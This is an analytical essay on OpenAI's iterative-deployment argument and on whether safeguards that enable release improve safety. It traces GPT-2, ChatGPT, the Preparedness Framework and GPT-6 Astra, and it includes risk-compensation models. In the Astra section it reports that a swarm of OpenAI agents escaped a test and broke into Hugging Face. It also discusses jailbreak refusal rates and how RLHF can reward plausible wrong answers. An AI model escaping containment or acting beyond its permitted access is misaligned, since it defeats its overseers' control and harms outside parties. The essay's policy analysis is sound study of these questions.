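# Iterative deployment as a reason to welcome safety techniques that enable release

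## What is iterative deployment, and how did OpenAI come to it?

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems and using what the developer learns from each release to make the next system safer. The term is most closely associated with OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, which traces the idea to its 2019 release of a text generator called GPT-2. OpenAI claims that this approach reduces the danger from later and much stronger systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is generally smarter than humans.

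If the claim is true, it changes how one should judge a good deal of safety research. Without some safety techniques, a developer would withhold a model or release it later. Someone who accepts OpenAI's argument has two reasons to welcome such a technique, because it reduces the harm from the current model and lets the developer start learning from its use. But those who think releases mostly bring in money, rivals and imitators, and so shorten the time left to prepare for dangerous systems, may regret the technique even when it works. OpenAI's own argument has changed over time, and its reasons in 2019 were rather different from its reasons in 2026.

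### Kinds of release and kinds of safeguard

A developer releases a model by giving people outside the company access to it. It can keep the model on its own servers and let the public send requests through a website or an API, an interface that other companies' software can call. The developer can later shut off this access. Alternatively, it can publish the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take back the copies.

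Staged release means widening access to one system in steps, for example from chosen testers to paying users to everyone. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, describes the intervals between steps as time for the developer to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. The intervals have no standard length, and serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. A leak can also cut the process short. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days later. The developer also usually picks the testers, who may fear losing their early access if they report unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to address this.

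Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff, before a public release or without one. The developer learns only from its employees' habits and tasks, and the rest of the world neither adapts to the model nor benefits from it.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model, whether in its training, in the systems around it or in the rules on who may use it. A safeguard is release-enabling if the developer would release the model later, or not at all, without it.

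Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model itself. After its initial training, a language model only predicts how a text will continue, even if the text is an insult. In RLHF, the developer has the model write several answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate an answer. The developer then adjusts the first model over many rounds so that its answers score higher. The resulting model follows instructions and declines some requests, which does much to make it suitable for public release. However, when raters cannot tell a good answer from a plausible bad one, the training can reward the bad one. OpenAI has experimented with AI-written critiques that help raters notice flaws.

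A misuse classifier is a separate model that scores a user's request, or the answer as it is generated, for the likelihood of harm, without changing the original model. If the score passes a threshold, the developer's system blocks the exchange. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will then stop about ten innocent requests for every harmful one. A stricter threshold stops more innocent requests, while a looser one lets more attacks through. The protection also depends on the developer running the classifier, so it disappears once other people have the model's weights.

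### GPT-2 in instalments

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* and said that it would not release the model. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. About half of its samples on familiar subjects read reasonably well, but it could do poorly on technical ones. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company published a version less than a tenth of the size and kept back the training data and training code. It called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but that holding back the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to debate publication.

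The argument came quickly. Many academics thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

In May 2019 OpenAI released a medium-sized version of GPT-2 and called its policy "staged release", which it defined as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The purpose was to let people assess the models, discuss what they meant for society and study the effects after each stage. Today the term usually means widening the audience for a single model, whereas OpenAI was releasing a series of larger models, each a little more capable than the last. The GPT-2 release therefore falls somewhere between staged release in today's sense and iterative deployment.

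At the third stage, in August, OpenAI published a version with 774 million parameters and reported what it and its partners had found. Cornell researchers had shown people articles written by GPT-2 and selected by a human. In one group, 72% judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model. OpenAI planned to release the full version within months, but said it might reconsider if partners' findings or malicious use of the August version gave it reason to.

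In November OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model. Cornell's respondents had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version, so the full model was only slightly more convincing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low for use without other evidence. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted it could not know of every threat. Other organisations had by then released larger models, and OpenAI said it completed the staged release partly to give the field a full test case.

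Most of these findings came from surveys and laboratory work, some of it by partners who had the larger model before the public did. The main thing learned from public use was the lack of visible abuse. So the GPT-2 episode is better evidence for giving outside researchers early access than for learning from millions of ordinary users. OpenAI said it released the models in stages to allow time to study them and time for society to prepare. In 2019, those were reasons to go slower than it otherwise would have.

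### 2023: release as preparation for AGI

By February 2023, OpenAI was using the same reasons to argue for release. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it argued that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", and that it should achieve this by deploying successively more powerful systems and gaining experience with them. The essay called this "continuous deployment" and made three separate arguments, which later documents often treat as one.

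The first is that developers learn. OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it very difficult to plan "in a vacuum." It wanted to release systems, observe the results and correct problems quickly, and above all to avoid having only one chance to get things right. Releasing weaker systems first gives the developer practice while mistakes do less harm.

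Iterative deployment also gives society time to adapt. People, policymakers and institutions can see what the systems do, adjust the economy, pass regulation and work out what they want while the stakes are fairly low. This argument holds even if OpenAI learns nothing, but it requires the public to notice and act.

The remaining argument is that release spreads the benefits of AI. OpenAI said that more use would generally do good, and that wide access would bring more research, less concentrated power and new ideas from more people. This is mostly a case for having the technology at all, and someone could accept it and still doubt that release makes the next model any less dangerous.

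OpenAI also wrote in the essay that it "would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment shifted. The downsides it named were empowering malicious actors, creating social and economic disruption, and "accelerating an unsafe race". It did not say how to measure a shift in the balance or who would judge it. Still, in 2023 OpenAI conceded the critics' main point in principle, accepting that release can speed up a race and that enough acceleration would defeat the argument for releasing. It also suggested that leading developers might one day need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for training, and that slowing down at critical junctures would probably be important.

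### 2025: the argument from continuity

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, stated the premise that the earlier essay had mostly left implicit. OpenAI wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would leap from toy problems to changing the world, but that it now saw the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems.

OpenAI drew a different approach to safety from each view of AI progress. If progress comes in a leap, developers can only practice for it, by treating today's systems more cautiously than their abilities warrant. If progress is continuous, today's systems resemble later ones, and the way to make those safe is to learn from today's. OpenAI argued that release improves understanding of safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and puts AI's benefits in people's hands. It concluded that "in the continuous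 world view, deployment aids rather than opposes safety". As an example, it cited the launch of ChatGPT, which people in the field had seen as a setback or a chance to learn depending on which view they held.

The conclusion depends on that first phrase. If a new model can differ sharply from its predecessor, the lessons of the last release may not carry over. OpenAI partly admits this in the same post, calling insights from earlier models or other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's systems fit that description.

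The exit clause had changed as well. OpenAI still foresaw models whose risks would be unacceptable even relative to their benefits, but its stated response was now to find ways to reduce the risks "so that the benefits of the model can be realized", probably with tests in secure settings first. It might limit a model to trusted users, deploy it in a constrained environment, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. The race between developers had also dropped out of OpenAI's account, which sorted the possible failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. Altman's essay *Three Observations*, also from 2025, gave the adaptation argument briefly, saying that OpenAI launches products "early and often" partly so that society and the technology have time to evolve together.

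### The quarrel over GPT-2

OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example of its earlier caution, which it tied to expecting AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, worked closely on the release and later headed the company's policy research, publicly objected. Nolan (2025) reported the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage praised most of the post but thought it was wrong about GPT-2. He said OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He also wrote that "none of" the caution was based on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

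Brundage helped make the decision and has a stake in how people remember it, but OpenAI's 2019 posts from each stage largely match his account of the history. The February announcement contains no argument about AGI, and the concerns it lists are spam, fake news and impersonation, all of which the model itself could be used for.

His larger complaint concerned the burden of proof. He read the post as treating concerns as alarmist unless someone has "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and otherwise defaulting to "just keep shipping", which he called a very dangerous mentality for advanced systems. OpenAI could reply that the same post promises to act before risks fully materialise. But the way the company now uses GPT-2 gives Brundage some support. Nobody had found much misuse by November 2019, but that does not show the caution in February was a mistake, because a precaution can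 be reasonable given what people knew at the time and still turn out to be unnecessary. If OpenAI counts each such case as an error, it will learn from its own releases to be less careful. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, raised another worry with Nolan, that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them.

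### 2026: resilience and Astra

In *Our principles* (April 2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the fear of releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but said it had led the company to discover iterative deployment. In 2025 OpenAI had presented GPT-2 as the approach it had outgrown, whereas Altman described it as the origin of the present one. This partly settles the dispute over this history in Brundage's favour, though the two men still disagree about whether the worry was reasonable.

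Altman also broadened the adaptation argument, which in earlier documents had mostly been about giving society time. Under the heading of resilience, he wrote that society must contend with each new level of AI capability, understand it and integrate it. His examples were protections people would have to build: defences that work against any pathogen, in case models make new ones easier to create, and the rapid use of AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He added that iterative deployment was not the company's only safety strategy, and that there would be periods when OpenAI had to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This partly restores the 2023 exit clause, with outside bodies now involved. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the five principles as also justifying OpenAI's business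 decisions, and pointed out that wide access to AI is compatible with OpenAI remaining a central provider.

OpenAI most recently restated its case for iterative deployment with GPT-6 Astra. In August, Altman said that OpenAI did not think it a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few", as Benzinga reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be 'Generally Available'* (2026), but he warned that the model's hacking abilities needed more safety work. On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Around the same time, Altman published a long post on X, much of which The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, carried in an agency report. He wrote that the world "needs to understand where AI is going and how models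 perform in ...", which combines the learning and adaptation arguments. He then gave a reason that he called more important: the world "will need aligned AI to manage the future phases of this transition". Aligned AI reliably acts on human intentions, so in this argument release also serves to put the tools for handling later systems into use before those systems arrive.

Reece (2026), a blogger who quoted the passage in *Astra*, added his own premise that a small elite cannot control the release of capable models anyway, because open-weight models from China will keep advancing whatever the leading laboratories do. This claim about what would happen without OpenAI's release does not appear in the Altman passage he quotes.

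Altman's post differs most from the earlier documents on speed. He wrote that capabilities and safeguards had to advance together, and that OpenAI had been "slowing things as needed" on the models after Astra. Two days later he told Axios (2026) that from then on the company would be "paced by" its progress on alignment and safety. These statements followed an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents ran on an unreleased model, so holding a model back had not kept the harm inside the company.

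In an interview with Fortune, which Mint reported in early October in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, Altman called that episode the "biggest single redirection" in the company's safeguards and policy. He said that no laboratory had solved alignment and that he would tell investors if safety required a decision against their interests. The closest he came to a numerical limit was saying that a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, which is far too loose to decide whether any particular model should be released.

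## Why would gradual release make release-enabling safeguards good for safety?

If gradual release makes later AI systems safer, then a safeguard that makes a release possible seems to help as well. OpenAI does not spell out that inference in its main statements on the subject, but it supplies most of the steps. The full argument runs like this:

1. Releasing a series of gradually stronger models teaches developers how to make the next one safer, and gives everyone else time to prepare.
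2. Some safeguards permit release. Without them, the developer would release a model later or not at all.
3. The learning and preparation remove more danger than the release adds. A release adds danger through the harm the model itself does and by bringing more dangerous systems closer.
4. So a safeguard that permits release makes AI safer, over and above the harm it prevents directly.

### What OpenAI says and what it assumes

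OpenAI explicitly makes the claim about learning and preparation. In 2025 it also came close to saying that safeguards permit release, when it committed to reducing unacceptable risks so that people could still benefit from a model. A company that works this way will release more, or sooner, whenever its safeguards improve.

OpenAI assumes, without arguing for it, that gradual release currently removes more danger than it adds. In its 2023 essay, it promises to change plans if that balance shifts, but it estimates neither the danger removed nor the danger added. The closest it comes to a test is saying, in the same essay, that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to increase. This is quite demanding, because a release that sped up both equally would fail. But nobody can apply the test without a measure of safety progress, and OpenAI did not propose one.

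The claim about learning also assumes that developers need to release a model in order to learn. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from scaling up a technology, from learning by waiting, which comes with the passage of time. Scaling up risks an irreversible expansion, while waiting delays the benefits. A release therefore deserves credit only for what the developer could not have learned by waiting, testing in the laboratory or letting its own staff use the model. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. That may well be true, but employees can work with an unreleased model.

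Society and researchers also need time to learn from each release. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, pointed out that OpenAI's argument, taken literally, supports releasing a model, waiting until society has adapted and researchers have learned what they can, and only then releasing the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought that society had not even partly adapted to any of them, and the alignment researchers he spoke to said they were already fully occupied with existing systems. If researchers are that far behind, an earlier release mostly adds to their backlog, and the safeguard that permitted it improves safety less than the argument implies.

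### The developer with a fixed risk tolerance

The main rival argument is that if a developer releases a model once its estimated risk is no higher than a fixed level, a new safeguard speeds up release without reducing the risk at release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the level is 0.5% and a newly trained model's estimated risk is 1%. Without a new safeguard, the developer spends six months testing and repairing the model until the estimate falls to 0.5%. With a safeguard that halves the risk, it releases the model today. Either way, the public gets a model with an estimated risk of 0.5%, but with the safeguard it gets the model six months earlier.

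*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents a formal model with the same property. In the model, a laboratory must keep the monthly chance of an irreversible loss of control over AI below a ceiling. In Gan's numerical scenario, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, and a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would need at least 17.2 months to close the gap. If safety research were twice as productive, that minimum would fall to about 8.6 months. Because the ceiling stays the same, the whole improvement shortens the time needed. Gan takes the scenario's values from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The scenario therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

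Economists call this kind of response risk compensation, and it can more than cancel the benefit of the extra safety work. Suppose a developer chooses how capable a model to release, C, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work done. The developer values a catastrophe at zero and success at C + k, where k is the value it places on carrying on without the model. Its best choice is C = S − k, or no release if S is smaller than k. With k = 1 and S = 1, it releases nothing, so there is no risk. With S = 2, it releases a model with C = 1, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 61%. With S = 10, the chance is 41%. The extra safety work increases the danger because it makes the developer willing to take a gamble it would otherwise have refused.

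This result assumes that fear of catastrophe is what holds the developer back and that extra capability remains valuable to it without limit. If a developer is already going as fast as it can, a safeguard can't speed it up and simply reduces harm. Before 2026, that arguably described most of the industry. Since the Hugging Face incident, however, Altman has said that OpenAI is slowing its newest models where safety requires it. To the extent that this is true, new safeguards now have more room to speed up development.

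Real developers may not have a fixed tolerance for risk. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a developer that will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. A better safeguard gives this developer more safety for the same sacrifice, and the release date need not move. With a fixed tolerance, a better safeguard would instead move the release date and leave the risk unchanged. Most developers probably fall between these extremes, using each improvement partly to lower risk and partly to release sooner.

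Redwood Research also doubts that a limit on risk would work as the simple model assumes. The post's author expects companies to impose a yearly risk of AI takeover of around 10% or 20%, which regulators would consider insane if they believed it. The author therefore thinks a company that officially met a strict limit would almost certainly have an inaccurate risk assessment. A developer that mainly wants to satisfy regulators, staff or the public has reason to pick the safeguards they find convincing. Such a safeguard could permit a release while doing little to make the model safe. This is the worst case for OpenAI's argument, because the release comes sooner and the actual risk is higher than anyone has agreed to.

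Compensation can occur without competitors, but rivalry often exaggerates it, according to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a tool for exploring trade-offs between safety and performance. Any single developer may tolerate too much risk, partly because other people would bear much of the harm from a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this effect separately from impatience for profits and the race to be first.

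Still, extra speed is not always dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If the firms restrain themselves, they settle at the threshold and advance as fast as safety does. Better safety research then speeds up AI by as much as it speeds up safety, as the critics would predict, but adds no risk. It also widens the range of conditions in which neither firm gains by abandoning restraint. However, racing can remain stable even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can advance. The model also takes safety progress as given, with no contribution from release, so it supports safety research in general but leaves open whether releasing models is a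 good way to do it.

### What would have happened otherwise

To judge a particular safeguard, one has to ask what the developer would have done without it.

The developer might have released the model on the same day without the safeguard. In that case the safeguard did not enable the release, and it reduces harm without reducing what people learn from deployment. Outsiders may struggle to recognise such a case, because a developer that announces a safeguard and a release together has a strong incentive to say the safeguard made the release possible. The benefit is slightly offset if the technique also makes the model more useful, as RLHF does, because the model may then attract customers and investment that speed up the whole field.

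Alternatively, without the safeguard, the developer might have released the model some months later. It is then unclear whether the safeguard helps, because the learning, the harm and the encouragement to rivals all start sooner. If the developer's risk tolerance is fixed, the later release would have carried the same estimated risk, so the safeguard's direct benefit largely disappears. Earlier release also increases exposure to danger. Gan uses "state hazard" for danger that builds up with each month that a model of a given capability exists, and "step hazard" for the danger of each advance to a stronger model. If the model would otherwise have stayed safely on a server, releasing it six months earlier adds six months of state hazard from its public use. It adds step hazard only if it also makes stronger models arrive sooner.

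Finally, the developer might never have released the model without the safeguard. In that case, everything people learn from the release counts in the safeguard's favor, and all the harm and acceleration that follow count against it. But the developer will usually release a successor, and a rival may release something similar, so the alternative is often a larger jump in capability a little later.

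A company may also keep using a model internally without releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival can respond. Release lets rivals see how far the leader has got, a benefit that OpenAI's own argument leaves out. But a developer could provide much of the same information by publishing test results for its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that hidden capabilities cause no danger until the firm deploys them, which understates the risk of secrecy, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

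### An invented example

A small calculation makes the open case easier to judge. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that there is a 10% chance, P, of a later catastrophe from a much more dangerous AI system, and that a safeguard brings the release of today's model forward by six months, m. Four more quantities matter:

- Each month of earlier experience reduces P by 1% of its value. Call this l, for learning.
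- Each month by which the release comes forward brings the dangerous system closer by some fraction of a month. Call this fraction a, for acceleration.
- Each month of preparation lost raises P by 2% of its value. Call this c, for the cost of lost time.
- The earlier release itself adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. Call this d, for direct harm.

Six months of earlier experience reduce P by 6% of its value, which is 0.6 percentage points. If a is 0.1, the dangerous system arrives 0.6 months sooner. That costs 1.2% of P, or 0.12 points. Adding the direct harm of 0.1 points gives a net change of −0.38 points, so the total risk falls from 10% to about 9.6%. In general:

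net change in risk = d + P × m × (a × c − l)

The sign depends heavily on a. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| a: months of acceleration per month of earlier release | Direct harm | Learning | Lost preparation | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.10 | −0.60 | +0.12 | −0.38 |
| 0.42 | +0.10 | −0.60 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.60 | +0.60 | +0.10 |
| 1 | +0.10 | −0.60 | +1.20 | +0.70 |

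With these numbers, the safeguard reduces risk overall as long as each month of earlier release brings the dangerous system forward by less than about 0.42 months, or roughly 13 days. At a = 0.5, the learning exactly offsets the lost preparation, leaving only the direct harm. A stricter calculation would compound the percentages instead of adding them, but this makes little difference over six months. With a = 0.1, the compounded result is −0.37.

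Suppose the developer could have learned half as much through laboratory tests and internal use alone. The release then deserves credit for only half the learning, so l falls to 0.5% and the break-even value of a drops from 0.42 to about 0.17. The result therefore depends heavily on how much a developer can learn only from the public's use of a model. The safeguard's direct effect, on the other hand, may count less against it. If the later release would have caused as much harm as the earlier one, d is zero and, with l still at 1%, the break-even value rises to 0.5.

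This argument for release is weaker if the later danger is smaller. If P is 1% instead of 10%, six months of learning reduce the risk by only 0.06 points, less than the 0.1 points of direct harm, so the earlier release raises total risk even if it accelerates nothing. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely therefore has little reason to accept the argument, though they may well favour release for its ordinary benefits. It should appeal most to people who think later systems are very dangerous, and many of those people are also the most worried about acceleration.

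Nobody has measured *a*, but Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, offered an informed guess in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). His guess was that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. If a similar release would otherwise have followed six months later, *a* is between about 0.04 and 0.15, below the break-even value of 0.42. A commenter who disagreed with him thought that the investment ChatGPT attracted would shorten timelines three to five times as much as other spending on AI. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's range would push its upper end past 0.42. Both figures are guesses, but they differ enough to change whether *a* is below break-even.

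### What the formula leaves out

Rival developers affect nearly every term. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, the public will soon have the same capability anyway. Holding back then sacrifices less learning, because everyone can study the rival's model, and prevents less acceleration. But a release can also provoke competitors to hurry, which raises a. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of the race to AGI in which each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety as more firms enter. A release that convinces new firms to enter the market could therefore cause harm that no estimate of one developer's timetable would include.

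The formula also treats every month as equal. Alexander describes a belief, common among people who favour moving fast early, that a month spent studying systems close to the dangerous level is worth more than a month spent on today's chatbots. On that view, a developer should race now and use its lead to slow down later. Alexander doubts this plan because laboratories that thought they had a lead have lost it within months, and because it relies on the same companies showing restraint when the stakes are highest. But if late months are worth more, the case against acceleration is also stronger. An early release that removes a month just before the dangerous system arrives would do more harm than the average value of c suggests, and the lessons of an early chatbot may be worth less than the average value of l.

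The formula assumes that six more months of use will reveal faults and that developers will correct them. If a model has a fault that appears only in rare conditions or at higher capability, those months could make the developer more confident without making the system safer. The learning term l would then be zero, or negative if the false confidence led to a less cautious release of the next model.

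The calculation also compares averages, which don't show that some releases close off later choices. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a developer that scales up more slowly keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives, because an expansion cannot be undone. They conclude that a regulator unsure what a firm knows or wants should cap how fast the technology can grow, and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. Releasing a hosted model may give up little of this option, because the developer can withdraw the model. Publishing a model's weights gives up much more, so two releases with the same expected change in risk may justify different decisions.

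## Do safeguards decide whether a model is released?

Under OpenAI's argument, a safeguard earns extra credit for enabling release only if the developer would otherwise have waited. RLHF is the technique people most often credit with making chatbots fit for the public, but it is a weak example because OpenAI was already selling access to a language model without it. The company's later rules on dangerous capabilities are better evidence that safeguards affect release. In 2026 OpenAI delayed one model while it strengthened the safeguards, and withheld another that had behaved badly in tests.

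### RLHF and the launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to selected customers through an API in June 2020 and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 with RLHF. The model continued text and did not reliably follow instructions, so a customer who wanted a summary had to write a prompt that a summary would naturally follow. In January 2022 OpenAI replaced GPT-3 as the default with InstructGPT, a family of models it had built by applying RLHF to GPT-3.

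*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the models' outputs, mostly on requests from OpenAI's customers. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in about 85% of comparisons, and in about 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The RLHF stage for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's original training.

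The safety results were more mixed. When the answer was supposed to come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. When the prompt asked for something offensive, InstructGPT's output was more offensive than GPT-3's. OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and getting better at following instructions includes getting better at following harmful ones.

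OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way from a later model and launched it in November 2022. It described the launch as a step in its iterative deployment and credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful answers, but warned that ChatGPT would still sometimes comply with harmful requests. Safety and usefulness are hard to separate here, since invented answers make a chatbot worse in both respects. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-3 to programmers without RLHF. But a free chatbot for the general public would probably have been too erratic for many people to use, so RLHF enabled that release, mainly by making a product people wanted. Researchers still disagree about how much ChatGPT's success sped up the field.

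### High, Critical and "sufficiently minimized"

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three abilities that could cause such harm: biological and chemical work, cyberattack, and speeding up AI research.

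OpenAI first runs automated evaluations on a version of the model that rarely refuses, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. It treats the result as a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to use a model. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff appointed by the company's leadership. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deeper study that may involve outside experts. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, or ask for more testing or stronger safeguards.

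A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. In cybersecurity, for example, it might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches Critical when it opens a new route to severe harm, one with no ready precedent, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. Until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, the 2025 text requires it to "halt further development".

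OpenAI attaches no number to "sufficiently minimize". AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety commitments, complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the phrase "doesn't really say anything", because one could apply it to any dangerous capability. OpenAI does describe evidence it might accept, such as evidence that users cannot get past the model's refusals, that monitors catch abuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access. But it presents the specific measures as examples and does not promise to use them. One example is "iterated deployment to wider user groups" with careful monitoring, so OpenAI counts gradual release as a safeguard that can justify further release.

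OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The company's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without it, and under the framework the group cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework is therefore a demanding internal procedure, but its central standard depends on the judgment of people who are also responsible for the company's revenue.

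### The rival clause

The framework also lets OpenAI change its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, then judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the same conditions more briefly. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

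There is a sensible case for it, because withholding a capability from everyone else prevents little harm if attackers can already get it from an unprotected rival. But the last condition sets a low floor. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 90%. If OpenAI judged that the rival had already given attackers most of what they wanted, it could in principle lower its own safeguards to any level above 20%. Other developers could then cite OpenAI's new level to justify weakening theirs.

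A rival's behaviour can also affect the decision without the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and there is no separate duty at that step to announce that a rival's conduct changed the decision.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). After the Hugging Face incident, the company announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that a new version was being prepared. In its posts of 18 August and 1 September 2026 on its most capable models, OpenAI neither withdrew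 the rival clause nor relied on it.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also stopped RL training for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls.

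In the tests that settled the rating, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. On that test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after it first raised the possibility.

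OpenAI layered the safeguards so that an attacker would have to defeat several. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers that detect and can block abuse, and searched past conversations for misuse. The model refused a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell by nearly a factor of five.

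That is a large improvement, but it covers only one layer, the model's refusals, and OpenAI chose the prompts. An attacker can also try more than once. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the other layers would stop some of them, so this calculation only illustrates why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone.

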